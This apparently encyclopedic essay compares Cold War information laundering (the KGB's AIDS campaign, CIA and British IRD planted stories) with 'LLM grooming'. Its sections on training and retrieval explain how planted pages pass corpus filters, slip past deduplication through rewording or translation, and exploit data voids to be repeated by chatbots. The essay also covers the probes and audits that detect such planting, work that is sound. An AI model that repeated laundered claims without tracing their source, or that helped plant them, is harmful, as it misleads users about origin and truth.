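# Information laundering into AI training data and retrieval, compared with Cold War disinformation

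## What information laundering is, and how text reaches a language model

Information laundering means passing a message through intermediaries so that its audience loses track of its source and trusts the message more than it would trust the author. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union did this through newspapers, scientists and front organisations, and Western governments planted stories of their own. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also act as intermediaries, because they learn from text that other people published and often look up more when answering.

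### Disinformation and active measures

Disinformation is false or misleading material that somebody spreads in order to deceive. The US State Department, in *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), described it as "a deliberate attempt to deceive public or governmental opinion", in speech or in writing. A shopkeeper who believes a planted rumour and repeats it has his facts wrong, but he is not practising disinformation, because he does not intend to deceive anyone. Many of the people who spread a planted story also believe it.

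Active measures are a wider category than disinformation. The term translates the Russian *aktivnyye meropriyatiya*, and the State Department used it for covert or deceptive operations that supported Soviet foreign policy, as distinct from spying and ordinary diplomacy. Service A, a unit of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, ran the covert operations in coordination with the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Besides disinformation and forgery, the Soviet Union used foreign communist parties, front groups such as the World Peace Council, and agents of influence, who hid their KGB connection while pursuing careers in politics, the press or universities.

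Sources disagree on whether open propaganda counts as an active measure. The State Department kept the two apart, while Godson (2017), a scholar of government testifying to the US Senate, counted overt techniques as well as covert ones. Overt and covert techniques overlap in practice. In the State Department's example, Novosti, an official Soviet news agency, continues to quote a forged document after the United States has exposed it, so an openly Soviet outlet keeps a covert forgery in circulation.

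European officials now tend to use the newer phrase "information manipulation". *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) adopts a three-part test for it that requires a coordinated campaign, false or knowingly distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm.

### One claim, three hops

Money launderers work in three stages. In placement, they get illicit cash into the financial system. In layering, they move it between banks, companies and countries until investigators struggle to trace it to its owner. In integration, they turn it into lawful-looking assets, such as a house or a share portfolio. The German Marshall Fund's *Online Information Laundering* (2018) applies the same three stages to false stories.

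Suppose a government wants to wreck a neighbour's plan to lease a port to a foreign company. Its intelligence officers make up a story that the company has buried forty-one drums of reactor waste under the new pier.

In the first hop, a step in the chain where the claim moves to a new carrier, the story appears in a small weekly newspaper in a third country. The government secretly funds the paper, which makes it a surrogate outlet, a publication that looks independent of the state whose material it carries. The weekly prints a letter from "a harbour engineer" who prefers not to give his name, and hardly anyone reads it. This step is called placement, and the weekly serves as the shell company. A paper that has printed football results for ten years works better than a new one. Money launderers buy "shelf companies", dormant firms with some history, for the same reason, and the German Marshall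 Fund describes a similar trade in social media accounts, where older ones cost more.

The next steps are layering. At the second hop, a news site elsewhere that needs stories and has no tie to the government runs the headline "Engineer warns of nuclear waste under pier" and credits the weekly. The article presents the letter as a report and its anonymous author as an expert. Other sites copy the article and cite one another, a pattern that the German Marshall Fund calls cascading citations. The government's official news agency can then run the story too and accurately attribute it to the foreign press.

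On the third hop, the claim reaches a national newspaper in the country that owns the port. An opposition politician has asked the minister about the waste, and the paper covers the question, mentioning "international media reports". At this stage, called integration, the claim is part of ordinary political news. A careful reader who searches for the story will find a dozen articles from several countries, and would have to follow the citations back three steps to learn that they all come from one letter.

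From the second hop onwards, nobody in this chain has to lie, because each outlet correctly names the place where it found the story. Checking the attribution in any single article will therefore turn up nothing wrong, so an investigator has to trace the story back through the whole chain. The detail of the forty-one drums helps because two writers are unlikely to invent something so odd independently, so any article that contains it probably descends from the letter.

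Real laundering chains are less orderly than this outline. Harrell, Master and colleagues note in *Tactics and Techniques of Information Operations* that stages can merge or be completed by accident, and that some carriers are "accidental actors" who never meant to help. CIMA's *Information Laundering and Globalized Media* describes a range from coordinated campaigns to lazy "churnalism", the recycling of other outlets' copy. The outline still fits the best-known Cold War case, Operation Denver, the Soviet campaign that blamed the United States for AIDS. Linvill and Warren (2023) use that campaign to illustrate the outline in *Infektion's Evolution*.

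### Where the concept comes from, and where the comparison fails

The idea of information laundering began in work on online racism, not on states. Klein used the term in a 2012 article and in *Hate Speech in the Information Age* to explain how racist material moves from extremist websites into ordinary discussion through search engines, political blogs and social networks. No organiser has to direct this movement. Korta's *Fake News, Conspiracy Theories, and Lies* (2018), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, extended Klein's theory to other kinds of falsehood and added the stages of placement, layering and integration. The German Marshall Fund piece described the same three stages that year, and Harrell and colleagues credit it with founding the concept. But Klein's article is six years older, and Korta traces the idea to him, as do Linvill and Warren. The 2018 versions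 added the assumption that someone plans the laundering.

Definitions also differ on whether the message has to be false. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, defines laundering as legitimising "false or deceitful information" through intermediaries who gradually distort it and obscure its source. That definition leaves out the emails of John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, which both the German Marshall Fund and Linvill and Warren use as an example. US intelligence agencies concluded that Russian intelligence had stolen the emails and released them through invented personas and WikiLeaks. The intermediaries were used to hide who was releasing them. A definition based on hidden origin covers this case, the forty-one drums, and slanted but accurate news, which makes up much of what governments publish.

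Information laundering differs from money laundering in two ways. The first helps investigators. A bank transfer takes money out of the account it leaves, but a claim stays behind at every hop, so the original letter can still be found in the weekly's back issues. The second helps the launderer, because copying a claim takes almost no effort. Criminals practise "smurfing", splitting $100,000 into fifty deposits of $2,000 so that no single one attracts attention. The German Marshall Fund uses "informational smurfing" for spreading one message over hundreds of accounts and sites, each of which can carry the whole message.

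### The training route

Text can enter a chatbot's answers in two ways. The slower one goes through training.

Text's path to a language model starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has collected pages this way for years, and many developers and researchers build their training datasets from its files. Commercial developers rarely publish their own datasets, so people who look for propaganda in training data often search Common Crawl. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research lab on disinformation, did so for *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).

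The corpus builders then strip out menus and advertisements and filter what remains. Typical filters discard pages that are very short, full of symbols or highly repetitive. Others score a page by how closely it resembles text the builders consider good, or drop sites on a blocklist. None of these steps checks whether a page is true, so a false page passes as easily as an accurate one if it is equally fluent and well formatted.

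Deduplication comes next, and it bears directly on smurfing. A common method cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the resulting sets. The similarity of documents A and B is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two articles contain 300 runs each and share 280, the union has 320 and the similarity is 280/320, or 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, the builders keep only one of them. A thorough rewording that shares 30 runs with the original scores 30/570, about 0.05, so they keep both versions. They also keep translations, which share almost no runs with the original.

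The text that survives goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. Each surviving article slightly raises the probability of "reactor" after "under the new pier lie forty-one drums of". The parameters don't store the article as a document, and they usually contain no record of which site the words came from. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to treat doubtful claims with some care, so a claim can affect the parameters without appearing in an answer.

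### The retrieval route

The faster way is retrieval, which means fetching pages when somebody asks a question. A search engine has already crawled the web and built an index, roughly a list of which pages contain which words or deal with which subjects. When a user asks about the port, the chatbot's software turns the question into one or more search queries. The search engine ranks the matching pages, and the software copies passages from the top few into the model's input next to the question. The model then writes a summary, usually with links, without any change to its parameters.

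Every page that survives filtering has some effect in pretraining, though usually a tiny one. Retrieval gives the model the full text of a few top-ranked pages, and the other pages have no effect. A launderer who targets retrieval needs to rank highly only for the questions they care about.

That is easiest where nobody else has written anything on the subject. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) calls search terms "data voids" when the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Before the letter in the weekly, no page connected the pier with reactor waste, so a search for the two together finds the planted story and its copies. *Data Voids* is about search engines, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) extends the argument to chatbots, which have to draw on the same limited material when they answer.

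### Time, attribution and removal

A planted page can reach a chatbot through retrieval within hours, once a search engine has indexed it. Reaching one through training takes at least months, because a crawler has to find the page, corpus builders have to process the crawl, and the developer has to train, test and release a model. Any influence the text has on the model then lasts as long as people use that model or another built on it.

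Retrieval usually leaves a visible source. A user who sees a link can judge the outlet, but the link leads only to the last hop. If the chatbot cites the national newspaper, the user learns nothing about the weekly or the people who paid for it, and the chatbot's answer in effect becomes a fourth hop. When the claim comes from training data, the model generates it in new wording with no link, and if the user asks for a source, the model may generate a plausible but unrelated one.

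Text is also easier to remove from retrieval than from a trained model. The publisher can take a page down, the search engine can drop it, or the developer can block the whole site, and later answers will no longer draw on it. The claim may still appear elsewhere, and Sadeghi argues that blocking known propaganda domains fails because new domains appear and other sites carry the same stories. (She works for NewsGuard, which sells AI developers a feed of debunked claims, so she has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though her reasoning holds without it.) Nobody can remove a single article from a trained model as cleanly. Developers can train the model to avoid a claim or filter its output, and researchers are working on "unlearning" methods, but the reliable remedy is to delete the text from the corpus and train again. Developers who do this have to find every copy, including those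 in old crawls, which generally keep pages that their publishers deleted long ago.

### Planting text and testing for it

LLM grooming is the publication of material to get large language models to absorb or retrieve it and then repeat it. The term comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), which applied it to the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. The organization distinguished grooming from data poisoning, an attack that compromises a dataset to disrupt a model's output, and called grooming more covert. It also acknowledged that the success of grooming depends partly on how thoroughly developers remove duplicate text, which outsiders do not know. Because the term describes a purpose, separate evidence is needed to establish whether a given network has that purpose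 and whether its efforts have any effect.

One of the two main tests researchers use is the memorization probe, in which they give a model the beginning of a known text and check whether it reproduces the rest. If the model continues a distinctive paragraph word for word with its search function off, the paragraph was almost certainly in its training data, though it may have come from a different site than the one under suspicion. Failure to reproduce the text is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because models learn from a lot of text that they can't reproduce.

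Auditors ask one or more AI systems a fixed set of questions and score the answers. NewsGuard's analysts, for example, work from a database of false claims and question chatbots while posing as a voter or a worried parent. An audit's result depends on which claims the auditors choose, how they word the questions and what they count as repeating a falsehood. It also depends on whether the chatbot can search the web. If it can, the audit measures both routes together, and the auditors cannot tell from the score alone whether a false answer came from the model's parameters or from a page it fetched.

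## The Soviet campaign that blamed the United States for AIDS

In the 1980s the KGB spread the story that American military scientists had created the AIDS virus. The story began as an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper and reached American evening television less than four years later. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, called its part Operation Denver, and historians now often use that name for the whole campaign.

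The story is false. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, descends from viruses of African apes and monkeys. Geissler and Sprinkle, in *Disinformation squared* (2013), give 1908 as the most likely year in which the main strain passed from chimpanzees to people. The earliest confirmed human infection, in Kinshasa, dates from 1959, more than a decade before anyone could splice genes. But nobody knew this in 1983, when two research teams had isolated the virus only that May and its origin was a data void, a subject on which little reliable information exists.

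### A letter in New Delhi

On 16 or 17 July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, printed a letter under the headline "AIDS may invade India: Mystery disease caused by US experiments". *Patriot* described the writer as a well-known American scientist and anthropologist who wanted to stay anonymous. He claimed that the Pentagon had sent government scientists to Zaire, Nigeria and Latin America to look for dangerous viruses, and that experts at Fort Detrick, an army research base in Maryland, had made a weapon from what the scientists found. He said the weapon might then have been tested on Haitian immigrants, drug users and gay men, and warned that Pakistan would be the next testing ground.

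Much of the surrounding detail was true. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation quoted in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*, put the mixture at about 20 percent forgery and 80 percent fact. Scientists at Fort Detrick had worked on germ weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. The warning about Pakistan, however, built on a fabrication from 1982, when the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* accused an American-run research centre in Lahore of breeding disease-carrying mosquitoes. The uproar forced the centre's director to leave the country.

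*Patriot* was a surrogate outlet. Ilya Dzhirkvelov, a KGB officer who defected in 1980, claimed that the KGB was behind the paper's founding and that he had worked on the launch, according to Spid.Center, a Russian website about HIV. Publishing the letter there gave the story an Indian publisher and a supposed American author, both of which separated it from Moscow. Researchers have never had access to the KGB's foreign intelligence archive, so they have no document showing who wrote the letter. Boghardt (2009), in *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, saw little doubt that the KGB did, and Geissler and Sprinkle, who dispute much else in his article, agree.

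A planted claim normally remains on record at each stage of its spread, but the letter in *Patriot* nearly vanished. When a *Times of India* reporter asked for a copy in 1986, the paper's editor offered to search the files but never produced one. A British reporter concluded that *Patriot* had not printed the letter. Geissler and Sprinkle used a copy from the US State Department, whose embassy in New Delhi had obtained it. The date on that copy, 16 July, and the page numbers, 2 and 7, were handwritten. In the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* (2019), two other historians, Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, place the letter on the front page of the 17 July issue.

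### Two quiet years, then Moscow

The letter had little effect. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) describes an incubation period in which only minor publications, mostly KGB-controlled or friendly to Moscow, carried the story. The State Department later listed retellings by year. According to Geissler and Sprinkle's summary, the list has one story for 1983, no entry for 1984 and 13 stories for 1985.

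The first firm evidence of a KGB campaign is a telegram of 7 September 1985, which Nehring found in the Bulgarian secret police archive. The KGB told its Bulgarian colleagues that it was working to persuade people abroad that AIDS came from secret American experiments with "a new type of biological weapon", and asked them to help. As support, it cited what it called facts already published in the press of developing countries, "in particular India", which referred to the *Patriot* letter. The KGB probably wrote that letter itself. If so, it was presenting its own planted story to an allied service as independent evidence.

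*Literaturnaya Gazeta* took up the story on 30 October 1985, in an article by Valentin Zapevalov titled "Panic in the West". He cited *Patriot*, which let him present the accusation as one already reported in the press of a non-aligned country. In December the weekly interviewed a Soviet virologist, who said the virus might be partly artificial but could not say how. Earlier that year the director of Moscow's leading virology institute had told another Soviet newspaper that AIDS seemed to have come from monkeys in central Africa.

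### The Segals' study

Jakob Segal, a biologist in East Berlin, gave the story its first scientific argument. He was a Soviet citizen and a convinced communist who had retired from Humboldt University in 1971. His wife Lilli, who helped him with the literature, had survived Auschwitz and was studying the crimes of Nazi doctors, so she had personal reasons to believe that scientists could do what the story alleged.

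In *AIDS: Its Nature and Origin*, the Segals argued that HIV combined two known viruses, the human virus HTLV-1 and visna, which infects sheep. Jakob Segal reasoned that viruses do not reproduce sexually, so these two could not have exchanged genes naturally and somebody must have joined them in a laboratory. He concluded that this happened in a high-security laboratory that had opened at Fort Detrick in 1977. He claimed that the army tested the virus on prisoners who had volunteered in return for their freedom, and that they showed no symptoms, were released, and carried it to New York.

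Biologists had known since the 1940s that viruses exchange genes naturally. Benno Müller-Hill, a West German geneticist to whom Segal sent his ideas in December 1985, told him that he had not proved his case and that it would be irresponsible to publish such a serious accusation. Segal's study persuaded few specialists, but it gave other readers a named laboratory, a date and a mechanism. The English version that Geissler and Sprinkle examined had 52 pages and 77 references.

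It also removed the link to New Delhi. Segal knew where the suspicion had appeared earlier, because he mentioned *Literaturnaya Gazeta* and an Indian newspaper, whose name he got wrong, in his first letter to Müller-Hill. But the Segals cited neither article in anything they published. A reader who checked their sources would have found scientific literature, with nothing to suggest that the accusation had first appeared in a paper with KGB ties.

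### Harare and the African press

At the end of August 1986, the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that declared themselves neutral between the superpowers, met in Harare, Zimbabwe. Delegates and journalists could pick up a brochure of the Segals' work, *AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA*. The Segals said that they had supplied the material and that African journalists had put the brochure together.

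The brochure's title explains much of its appeal. Western scientists were arguing, correctly but with little evidence yet, that the virus came from Africa, and many Africans took this as an attempt to blame them for the epidemic. With the brochure, they could cite two scientists to reject that blame. In the following weeks, newspapers in Africa, India and elsewhere reported the Segals' findings. The Soviet press often described the couple as French, which hid their Soviet citizenship and East German address. The KGB told the Bulgarians in 1987 that Segal's writings had "gained considerable resonance in African countries".

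### Western newspapers and television

On 26 October 1986 the *Sunday Express*, a British tabloid, ran an interview with Jakob Segal. According to East Carolina University, the tabloid was the first major Western news outlet to carry a story based on his claims. Five days later *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, printed a cartoon of an American officer buying a test tube of AIDS virus from a scientist. The caption attributed the accusation to "some Western experts".

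The story reached a mass American audience on 30 March 1987, when Dan Rather reported it on the CBS Evening News without a reply from the US government. His source was an Associated Press summary of Soviet media allegations, so the broadcast did little to hide where the charge came from. But it put the story on the most trusted kind of American news programme, before an audience that no Soviet outlet could reach. According to Selvage, the KGB was pleased that foreign journalists were taking up the claims unprompted.

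Schoen and Lamb report that in 1987 alone the story appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet-controlled press, and that outlets in over 80 countries reprinted or broadcast it in 30 languages. The State Department's list has 92 stories from 1987, though it stops that July, compared with 49 from all of 1986. These figures measure how widely editors published the claim, not how many people believed it.

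The Soviet government disavowed the story in October 1987, under American pressure, but it kept spreading. In 1989 public television in West Germany showed the documentary *AIDS – die Afrikalegende* ("AIDS: the Africa legend") three times, and Channel Four broadcast an English version in Britain in 1990. The film presented the Segals sympathetically, alongside Western critics of American germ-weapons research and African scientists who called the theory of an African origin racist. Stasi officers told the Bulgarians that they had secretly helped to pay for the film. The two filmmakers deny this and say they had no contact with the Stasi. One of them sued for defamation, and *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* (Geissler and Sprinkle, 2019) reports that in 2017 a German appeal court found Geissler and Sprinkle's analysis persuasive. The officers' claim is poor evidence that the Stasi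 helped to pay, but they also asked their allies to help distribute the film, so they thought it useful regardless of who had paid for it.

### Borrowing in both directions

The suspicion that the US government had made AIDS existed before the KGB spread it. Some gay Americans voiced it in 1983, as friends died and the Reagan administration did little. Many Black Americans also found it credible, with reason, because the US Public Health Service had observed syphilis in Black sharecroppers at Tuskegee from 1932 to 1972 without giving them effective treatment. In an interview with The MIT Press Reader, *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020), Selvage describes how the KGB took up these theories, named Fort Detrick as the place where AIDS was made, and spread the result worldwide. American conspiracy theorists then cited texts connected with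 the KGB campaign, and Soviet outlets cited the conspiracy theorists.

In late 1985, Soviet media took eight weeks to turn a Soviet suggestion that the AIDS virus was man-made into a British expert's finding. The expert was John Seale, a London specialist in venereal disease, who wrote in a medical journal that August that the virus had probably come from a monkey. He then read the two articles in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, which he later said led him to take seriously the idea of a man-made virus. On 20 December a British communist newspaper reported his change of mind. On 26 December Moscow Radio told its English-speaking listeners that Dr Seale of Britain had "concluded" that the virus was artificial, and added that there was ample evidence of such work at a secret American laboratory. The broadcast as quoted omits that Seale thought a Moscow laboratory just as likely a source.

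The Californian doctor Robert Strecker was an equally awkward ally, because his brother and collaborator Theodore wanted communist scientists removed from laboratories. Soviet newspapers quoted Robert simply as an "American scientist", and he said in a 1988 videotape that Segal's views were compatible with his own. Lyndon LaRouche, a perennial right-wing presidential candidate, blamed Moscow instead. His organisation claimed that Soviet agents had infiltrated American health institutes and built the virus at the National Cancer Institute's facilities at Fort Detrick. Selvage thinks that LaRouche and the KGB borrowed from each other even while attacking each other.

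This makes it hard to establish who came up with anything beyond particular details of the myth. Geissler and Sprinkle suspect that it had several independent sources and that one of them may have reached New Delhi through the KGB. The arrangement took the KGB little effort because people who sincerely believed some version of the theory did much of the work without being recruited.

### The dispute over the Stasi

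Historians agree that the KGB ran a campaign. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, head of the Russian foreign intelligence service, admitted that the KGB had fabricated the articles. Historians dispute how much the Stasi contributed, and in particular whether it steered Jakob Segal.

Boghardt, then historian at the International Spy Museum, argued that the Stasi played a leading part. In his account, the KGB told the East Germans to take a "scientific approach", and they chose Segal. A colleague whom the Stasi had briefed probably gave Segal the "evidence" and encouraged him to look into it, without saying where it came from. When Moscow turned to other subjects, the East Germans became the campaign's main sponsor. Boghardt drew partly on Günter Bohnsack, a former officer in the Stasi's disinformation department, and Klaus Behling, a former East German diplomat.

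Geissler and Sprinkle checked this account against Stasi files and the Segals' own papers, and found that Segal was promoting himself. On 12 March 1986 he posted his paper to an editor in West Germany and a professor in Japan. The earliest Stasi document they found about the myth dates from later that year. In October a Stasi colonel was still trying to work out how the study had reached the United States, and guessed that a relative of the Segals had received it there. Behling had recalled that around 1987 the Stasi gave Segal the text of a 1969 Pentagon testimony about synthetic diseases, but Segal's papers show that he learned of the testimony from *The Guardian* and received the text from a West German reader in 1988.

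Geissler and Sprinkle also showed that one of Bohnsack's boasts was false. In a 1992 book, he and a fellow officer, Herbert Brehmer, claimed that the novelist Johannes Mario Simmel had innocently copied the Stasi's version of the story from material sent to him. But a scientist in Simmel's novel says that nothing indicates the AIDS virus escaped from a laboratory. Geissler and Sprinkle argue that such veterans inflated their record after German reunification, when they could claim credit without fear of punishment, and that historians then repeated the inflated version. They call the result "disinformation squared", or disinformation about disinformation.

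Selvage and Nehring rely on documents that the Stasi and the KGB sent to Bulgaria at the time, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In a plan of 3 September 1986, the Stasi's disinformation department promised the Bulgarians "a scientific study" proving that AIDS came from American weapons research, and discussions later that month show that it meant the Segals' work. In 1987 the KGB wrote of "joint efforts" with the Germans. On 6 September 1985, the day before the KGB's telegram, another Stasi office had opened a file on protecting AIDS researchers, in which it apparently registered the Segals. That office gave Segal at least one piece of advice before Harare, though nobody knows whether he took it. Geissler and Sprinkle think the Segals were registered earlier, for reasons unrelated to AIDS.

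Neither side is neutral. Geissler was a biologist in East Germany who argued publicly against Segal in the 1980s, and the agency that keeps the Stasi's files published the longer study by Selvage and Nehring. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch also destroyed about 90 percent of its records in 1989 and 1990, so a lack of written orders to Segal proves little.

The Stasi registered the codename "Denver" on 17 July 1986, four months after Segal had begun mailing out his paper, so the department was promising the Bulgarians a study that already existed. Segal probably reached his theory on his own, perhaps after seeing *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, and a few officers then tried to promote it and took more credit than they had earned. It is unclear how much they helped at Harare. The deputy head of the disinformation department hinted to the Bulgarians that his service had photocopied and distributed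 the brochure. Boghardt writes that four Stasi and 20 KGB officers handed it out, but the claim comes from Bohnsack, and another author who relied on Bohnsack gives the number of KGB officers as ten. None of the East German diplomats and journalists whom Geissler and Sprinkle questioned remembered any brochure.

If this reading is right, a volunteer gave the story its scientific authority, and an investigator who looked only for payments and orders would have missed that step.

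### A codename from one officer

Many people know the campaign as Operation Infektion. That name also comes from Bohnsack, whose office was not directly involved. Selvage and Nehring found the name "Denver" in Bulgarian and East German files on AIDS, but never "Infektion". The Stasi's reason for choosing "Denver" is unknown, though Selvage wonders whether an officer misheard "Detrick" or had been watching *Dynasty*, which West German television showed as *Denver-Clan*.

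The wrong name spread much as a laundered claim does. Boghardt put it in the title of his article, which appeared in the CIA's journal and won a prize. Journalists then took it up, including those at the *New York Times*, which used it for a video series on Russian disinformation. It also appears in Gulf News' *Fingerprints of Russian disinformation*, which carries the headline of a December 2017 *Times* article. When Selvage and Nehring searched Google in October 2019 for "Infektion" together with "AIDS" and "KGB", they got 86,700 results. Those results don't confirm the name, because they repeat one man's recollection. Selvage (2019) corrected the name again in the abstract of *Operation “Denver”*, a separate article for the *Journal of Cold War Studies*.

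### "Fort Detrick" as a tracer

Selvage and Nehring propose "Fort Detrick" as a tracer, a detail that marks later copies of a planted story, as the forty-one drums did in the port example. Theories blaming the US government were circulating in 1983 without the KGB's help, but the KGB made Fort Detrick famous as the supposed birthplace of AIDS. Selvage and Nehring write in the Wilson Center post that when a present-day website names the base as the birthplace, this suggests "at least an indirect KGB influence".

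That wording is suitably careful, because Fort Detrick was the obvious candidate for anyone who knew the history of American germ weapons, and two writers could have named it independently. Stranger details would be better tracers of copying, such as Segal's pairing of HTLV-1 with a sheep virus, or the prisoners who carried the infection to New York. A tracer is not evidence of motive, though, since LaRouche's followers named Fort Detrick in order to accuse the Soviet Union. Tracers also fail when someone retells the story without the detail, as Russian outlets have since done.

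### Reuse since 1992, and the deaths in South Africa

After Primakov's admission, Russian state media could not easily repeat the original accusation, although the French edition of the state news agency Sputnik still cited Segal's Fort Detrick thesis in February 2018. More often, they made similar accusations about other diseases. During the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013, Russian outlets claimed that the United States, Britain and apartheid South Africa had designed the virus to kill Africans. In 2018 they accused an American-funded laboratory in Georgia of testing germ weapons on local people and endangering Russia, much as the *Patriot* letter had warned Indians about Pakistan. When Covid-19 appeared, Selvage expected similar claims from Russia. He was more surprised that Beijing apparently adapted the Soviet story to the new virus.

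The most serious harm linked to the campaign occurred in South Africa. Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, and his health minister came to believe conspiracy theories about AIDS they had found on the internet. According to Selvage, these included the Fort Detrick story. The government promoted unproven remedies and delayed antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus. Selvage cites an estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths.

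That number measures the effect of withholding treatment, whatever led the government to do it. The Fort Detrick story cannot have been the whole reason, because a person can believe that the Pentagon made HIV and still want drugs against it. Selvage suggests that people who think scientists lied about the origin of the virus may also reject their medical advice. Nicoli Nattrass, a South African economist, has pointed to research in her country and the United States in which people who believed AIDS conspiracy theories were less likely to get tested or keep taking their medicine, and more likely to have risky sex. Those studies found an association, and distrust may well have come before the beliefs, particularly among people who had lived under apartheid or knew about Tuskegee. Selvage and Nehring hold the KGB and the Stasi responsible for "at least some" of the damage. The evidence supports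 that claim, but it isn't enough to work out how many of the 300,000 deaths would have occurred without the campaign.

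## Western planted stories and their return to the home press

The United States and Britain planted stories abroad throughout the Cold War, often through the same kinds of intermediaries that the KGB used for Operation Denver. Some of those stories made their way back to the public of the country that planted them, which is known as blowback. Blowback was an awkward subject for the CIA, whose leaders maintained that its propaganda was only for foreigners.

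Two investigations produced most of the public evidence about the CIA's part in this. The Church Committee, a U.S. Senate committee that examined the intelligence agencies, published its final report in April 1976. It saw summaries of the agency's media relationships since 1951 and picked over 20 for closer study, but the CIA screened those files and removed the names. The *New York Times* published many names the next year. *Worldwide Propaganda Network Built and Controlled by the C.I.A* (Crewdson, 1977) drew on the newspaper's three-month inquiry, and many of the inquiry's sources were former officers who spoke anonymously.

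### How the CIA placed stories

At its peak in the 1960s, the CIA's network included more than 800 news organisations and individuals. They ranged in importance from Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to Eastern Europe, to a man in Quito whom one official called "third-string" and who could place an item in a local newspaper.

The agency owned stakes in some newspapers, including the *Rome Daily American* from 1956 to 1964. English-language papers suited it because they had an obvious reason to have American owners and reporters. But they were expensive, and the ownership was hard to hide. According to Crewdson, the agency turned down a chance to buy the *Brussels Times* because bribing a reporter was simpler and it had already bribed one.

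Other publications took CIA subsidies, sometimes without knowing it. The Congress for Cultural Freedom, a CIA-financed group in Paris, passed money to *Encounter* in Britain and *Quest* in India. *Argumenten*, a Stockholm magazine, received its money so indirectly that the editor did not know the source. Elsewhere the agency relied on a paid agent or a receptive editor, who could print useful stories and leave out harmful ones. Officials preferred an existing business to a new one because it gave better cover, much as money launderers prefer a shelf company.

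The CIA also owned Forum World Features, a London service that sold articles to newspapers. Its customers once included 30 American papers, among them the *Washington Post*. The agency felt it had to accept them because a real news service would hardly turn away American business, and one official said the sales "put us in a hell of a dilemma". Staff tried to send the American clients only legitimate news. Readers of the major American dailies never found out that the CIA controlled the service. According to the U.S. Senate report, which evidently describes the same service without naming it, the agency did tell senior officials at those papers.

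### Chile and Saigon

Salvador Allende, a Marxist, came first in Chile's presidential election in September 1970, and the CIA ran a press campaign against him while the Chilean Congress decided whether to confirm him. The agency began by supplying stories on set themes to outlets it could influence. By 25 September, its people in seven Latin American cities, including Mexico City, Lima and Buenos Aires, were reporting "continued replay" of the material, meaning that local media were repeating it. According to the cable summary published by the Senate committee, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had also carried items.

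That summary lists cities and newspapers but no headlines, so it is impossible to tell whether the two American papers copied Latin American reports, took the stories from a news agency or heard them from a CIA contact. *Halperin Alleges 4 Instances of CIA Exploiting the Media* (Jacobs, 1978) reports that Morton Halperin, a critic of the agency, described one such contact to a House subcommittee, in which the CIA gave a *Time* representative a false briefing about Allende. Still, the summary's writer listed the American coverage alongside the Latin American coverage in a cable about how well the campaign was going.

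A case from Saigon has fewer gaps. In 1974 and 1975 the CIA paid $170,000 a year for the publications of a Vietnamese institution it had helped create, which Crewdson identifies as the Vietnam Council on Foreign Relations. In the first hop, the council printed the material in an expensive magazine under its own name. In the second, South Vietnam's embassy in Washington sent the magazine to American readers, including the office of every senator and representative. The council also invited a group of congressmen to Vietnam and paid for some of their activities. According to the CIA's records, it did not intend to propagandise Americans, but it paid for material about a war on which Congress was voting, and members of Congress received that material as the work of independent Vietnamese.

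### Britain's Information Research Department

The Information Research Department (IRD) was part of the British Foreign Office from 1948 to 1977. It had 227 staff in 1960 and 362 in 1965. Much of its work was giving material, often based on intelligence, to people who would publish it without saying where they got it.

In *Techniques of Covert Propaganda*, Cormac, a historian at the University of Nottingham, transcribes a secret brief that the IRD wrote in June 1960 for talks with the Americans. It lists editors, journalists and academics in Britain who received IRD material and asked for briefings, a panel of people who wrote letters on request, and contacts abroad, some of whom took payment. Britain secretly owned the *Gulf Times* and controlled several news agencies, including the Arab News Agency. The IRD knew that these agencies could not compete with Reuters or the Associated Press,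 and wanted them to offer background that those agencies lacked. It also set up companies to publish anti-communist books, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Lessons from the Cold War’s disinformation front*.

A small section of IRD produced forgeries and invented organisations. *British “Black” Productions* (Cormac, 2022) examines about 350 of these operations, using files the government opened in 2019 and 2020. One invented organisation, the International Committee for the Investigation of Communist Front Organisations, supposedly had offices in Vienna, Cairo and six other cities. IRD issued at least twenty bulletins in its name, leaving gaps in the numbering to confuse the Soviets, and posted 500 to 1,000 copies of each to universities, student groups and the media.

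Most of the claims in this material were accurate, though selective, but its stated source was false. Cormac argues that the false source changed how readers reacted to the facts. During the Indonesian army's purge of communists in 1965, IRD forged Chinese statements to help the generals justify going further. The Foreign Office later judged that British propaganda had "marginally contributed" to the purge, in which 500,000 people died.

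### The forged Novosti release

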